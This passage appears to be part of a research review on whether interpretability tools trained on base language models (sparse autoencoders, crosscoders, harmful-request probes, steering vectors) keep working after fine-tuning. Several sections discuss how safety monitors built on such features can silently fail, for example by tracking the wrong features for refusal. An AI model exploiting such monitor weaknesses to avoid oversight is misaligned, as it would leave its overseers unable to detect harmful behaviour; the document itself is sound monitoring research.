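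This scale makes SAEs look better than they are, because 0 per cent means deleting the layer's activations. In Mistral-7B, that raised the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. A score of 98.85 per cent therefore corresponds to a loss about 0.10 above normal, and 99.01 per cent to about 0.09. The two SAEs' results are still close, but the comparison excluded unusually large activations (fewer than 1 per cent of the total), which the base SAE could not reconstruct.

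The same approach failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training. In later tests, the base model's SAE still worked fairly well on a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, but on a Gemma model fine-tuned on Python code the FVU was about 11, far worse than guessing the average.

This was partly predictable from the cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations, which averaged close to 1 for Mistral and 0.66 for Gemma. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Even in the Gemma model, about a tenth of the ordinary features still responded to much the same inputs as before. The Gemma model had been trained for chat before it was trained on the Python data, so the result does not show how much of the damage each stage caused.

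Galichin and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They separated the effect of fine-tuning from that of different text. On the base models, moving from web text to chat text increased the SAEs' FVU by about 5 per cent. Switching to the chat models on the same chat text added only another 2 to 3 per cent. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9 per cent better than those transferred from the base models, despite being trained on a quarter as much text.

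Most of the decline came from the text, which matters for small-data fine-tuning because the examples are often specialised. A base SAE may describe a fine-tuned model poorly on hospital letters because the SAE was trained on few of them, even if fine-tuning changed the model very little. Researchers can check this by running the base model on the same letters and measuring how well the SAE describes it.

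Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *DLM-Scope* that SAE features also stay stable through fine-tuning in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right.

### Whether the same features respond to the same inputs

An SAE can describe the base and the fine-tuned model equally well while using different features for each. Galichin and colleagues ran both models on identical text and compared the sets of active features, A and B, at each token:

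overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across models and layers. These figures look low partly because the denominator counts features active in either model. If each model has 100 active features, an overlap of 0.5 means that they share 67, and an overlap of 0.1 means that they share 18. The figures also cover only the tokens whose activations had changed most, defined as those with a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the two models. These were typically 13 to 17 per cent of all tokens, and the overlap on the others is presumably higher.

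On the same tokens, the SAE's reconstruction error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base models' activations, so the SAE's existing features captured much of what had changed. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones.

Galichin and colleagues use refusal as their main example. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. They computed this direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, then tried to rebuild it from the base dictionary. They used the 64 features whose activity in the chat model increased most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Removing either the rebuilt direction or the original one reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from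 100 to about 10 per cent. When they chose the 64 features using the base model's activity instead, removing the rebuilt direction reduced the share only to about 70 per cent. The two sets shared only 5 features.

This is strong evidence that existing features can take on a new role. It also means that someone who monitored the chat model using the features that respond to harmful requests in the base model would mostly be watching the wrong ones. But it doesn't show that drift fully explains refusal. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true one, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the true direction's squared length (0.51² = 0.26). The rest may include directions that the base dictionary lacks.

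According to Galichin and colleagues, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identifies a direction in a base model that reasoning fine-tuning amplifies to produce backtracking, where a model abandons one approach and tries another.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured drift after fine-tuning on much smaller datasets. Chopra trained all the weights of an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on one task at a time. Three tasks had 2,000 training examples, and the fourth, calling software tools, had 50. The table gives the cosine similarity between the model's activations before and after training, and between the corresponding codes from a fixed SAE with 262,144 features. Layer 7 is early and layer 22 is late.

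| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Codes, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

In the first task, the similarity of the late-layer codes fell to 0.740 after 400 examples and to 0.557 after 2,000. Training seems to have used each example only once, so the drift did not require repetition.

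### Why codes change more than activations

Chopra takes the low similarity of the codes as a sign that fine-tuning rewrites specific features while barely changing the activations as a whole. But the contrast could also come from how an SAE computes its codes, or from how cosine similarity works on activations.

The SAEs in this study give each feature a threshold, which can make a small change look large. A feature whose score is above its threshold keeps that score, and any other feature gets zero. Suppose two features have thresholds of 1, and fine-tuning changes their scores from 1.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 1.1. The scores before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the codes go from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1) and have a similarity of 0. The change is unimportant if the two features have nearly the same meaning, as can happen in a large dictionary.

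The activations could also have changed more than their cosine similarity suggests. Activations often have a large component that is much the same for every token, and an SAE subtracts an offset that can remove most of it. If an activation goes from (10, 3, 0) to (10, 1.5, 2.6), where the 10 is the shared component, the cosine similarity is 0.96, but without the shared component it is only 0.5. In this case a large change in the codes would be accurate, and the cosine similarity of the activations would understate it.

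Some simple controls could distinguish these explanations. Subtracting the average activation before comparing the models would show how much the shared component hides. Comparing the scores before applying the thresholds would show how much the thresholds add, and comparing reconstructions would show whether the features that replaced each other mean nearly the same thing. The most informative control may be to add random noise to the original activations until their similarity falls to 0.96. If the similarity of the codes also falls to about 0.56, the drop is weak evidence about fine-tuning in particular.

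The table shows that in layer 22, the activations changed slightly less in the refusal task than in the tool-calling task (0.980 and 0.976), but the codes changed much more (0.707 and 0.873). The effect on the codes therefore seems to depend on the direction of the activation change as well as its size, although the two tasks used different test examples, which could also affect the result.

Chopra also moved the original activations along the main directions of change and counted how many features switched on or off. Moving along a few of these directions switched unusually many features. But each step was as large as the typical change in that direction, so this test doesn't separate the effect of direction from the effect of size either.

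Chopra's result is compatible with that of Galichin and colleagues, because a dictionary can still reconstruct activations accurately when the codes have changed. But a monitor that tracks particular features depends on the codes, so accurate reconstruction is not enough to show that the monitor still works.

### Features that appear only in the chat model

A crosscoder can look for new features more directly. It is a type of SAE trained on two models at once, with one activity level fⱼ for each feature j and a separate direction for that feature in each model:

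reconstructed base activation = Σⱼ fⱼ d_base,ⱼ + b_base

reconstructed chat activation = Σⱼ fⱼ d_chat,ⱼ + b_chat

If a feature's direction has a length near zero in the base model but not in the chat model, it appears to be new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this test often gives the wrong answer. The usual crosscoder adds a penalty to its training loss to keep features sparse:

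penalty = Σⱼ fⱼ(‖d_base,ⱼ‖ + ‖d_chat,ⱼ‖)

This penalty can shrink a weak base direction to zero even though the base model uses it. It can also split a feature that both models have. If one shared feature has a direction of length 1 in each model, its penalty at an activity level of 1 is 2. Using separate features for the base and chat models also gives a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Splitting the feature therefore doesn't increase the penalty, and the chat model's feature then looks new.

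Minder and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed a more careful test of whether they were absent from the base model. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features in each batch and does not penalise the lengths, and most of its chat-only features passed the test.

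The remaining features were easy to interpret. Some respond to kinds of harmful request, others to false statements by the user or questions about the model's feelings. About 40 per cent respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, which rarely appear in pretraining data.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They split the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model in half by how specific they looked. Over the first few words of a response, adding the more specific half removed 50 per cent of the difference from the chat model's predictions, while adding the other half removed only 6 per cent.

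Some of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found may be the drifted features that Galichin and colleagues describe. Both studies looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B, and their findings seem to conflict because only Minder and colleagues found new features. But a crosscoder gives each feature a single activity level for both models, so it cannot represent a feature that the two models use on different inputs. A base feature that starts responding to harmful requests after chat training may therefore appear as a new one. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish such features from new ones.

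### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a simpler tool than an SAE: a classifier that predicts one property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compares it with a threshold. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, using 450 prompts, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model. The reasoning model was trained by distillation, which here meant supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples selected with the help of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

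Fine-tuning rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set of 2,474 prompts.

Geometry partly explains why the old probes still work. If fine-tuning rotates the direction that separates the two groups of prompts by 35 degrees, towards a direction along which the prompts otherwise hardly vary, the distance between the groups along the old probe's direction is still cos 35°, or 82 per cent, of the full distance. In the distilled models, the figure was 88 to 98 per cent. Directions unrelated to safety had rotated by similar amounts, so the effect of distillation was not specific to the safety direction.

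However, AUC measures only the ranking of prompts. If fine-tuning raised every prompt's score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would raise many more false alarms. Even before fine-tuning, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful in the separate set.

Narrower fine-tuning can weaken probes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained safety probes on two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models on refusals with LoRA. Standard probes held up less well than probes that use each activation's similarity to the activations of a fixed set of reference texts. These similarities may survive fine-tuning better because fine-tuning shifts the reference activations too.

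Steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, transfer less completely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained such vectors to improve performance in mathematics and moved them between related models. Vectors from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the base model 28 per cent of the improvement that vectors trained on the base model gave. In two other model families, vectors from the instruction-tuned version gave 36 and 38 per cent, and vectors from a version specialised in mathematics gave 32 and 74 per cent.

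Fine-tuning may disrupt steering more than probing, because steering needs the later layers to respond to the added vector in the right way, whereas a probe only has to separate two groups of activations. A probe that still works after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a steering vector from the same base model will still work.

### Evidence on overfit models

The fine-tuned models in these studies are mostly not the kind of model that small-data fine-tuning with many epochs produces.

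| Study | Fine-tuning data and epochs | Was the model overfit? |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | User conversations or synthetic arithmetic, mostly in models that others had already fine-tuned | Probably not badly, since the arithmetic models improved at an unrelated task |
| Wang and colleagues, on circuits | 1,600 to 4,000 examples per task, 2 to 4 epochs | Not by task, since accuracy on new problems rose, but possibly by loss |
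| Galichin and colleagues | General chat training by the models' developers | Unlikely |
| Minder and colleagues | General chat training by the model's developer | Unlikely |
| Chopra | 2,000 examples per task (50 for tool calling), apparently 1 epoch | Unlikely, since there was little or no repetition |
| Tsatsos | 800,000 examples for distillation, general training for the chat models | Unlikely |

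These judgements are based on the training set-ups, not on measurements of the generalization gap. No study seems to have varied the number of epochs on a small dataset and measured how well the base model's SAEs, probes or steering vectors still work afterwards. The evidence is about fine-tuning in general, not overfit models in particular.

The effect of training for more epochs is hard to predict. The circuits that Wang and colleagues studied changed less as training went on, which suggests that later epochs might change them little. But their runs ended after two to four epochs, while accuracy on new problems was still improving. The learning rate could matter more than the number of epochs, since Rofin and colleagues found that higher rates moved activations further even when models reached the same training loss.

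The usual tests could also miss changes specific to overfitting. If repeated training created directions for individual examples, as in the toy networks of Henighan and colleagues, the base dictionary would have no features for them. These directions would add unexplained variance on the training examples, while the average FVU on ordinary text might hardly change. A useful experiment would therefore measure FVU separately on training examples, held-out examples of the same kind and ordinary text, at several points before and after the best-validation checkpoint.

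The experiment would also need a second model trained for the same number of steps on fresh examples. If the base SAE fails on both models, longer training is the likely cause. If it fails only on the model with repeated examples, and mainly on those examples, that is much better evidence that memorisation changed the model's features.
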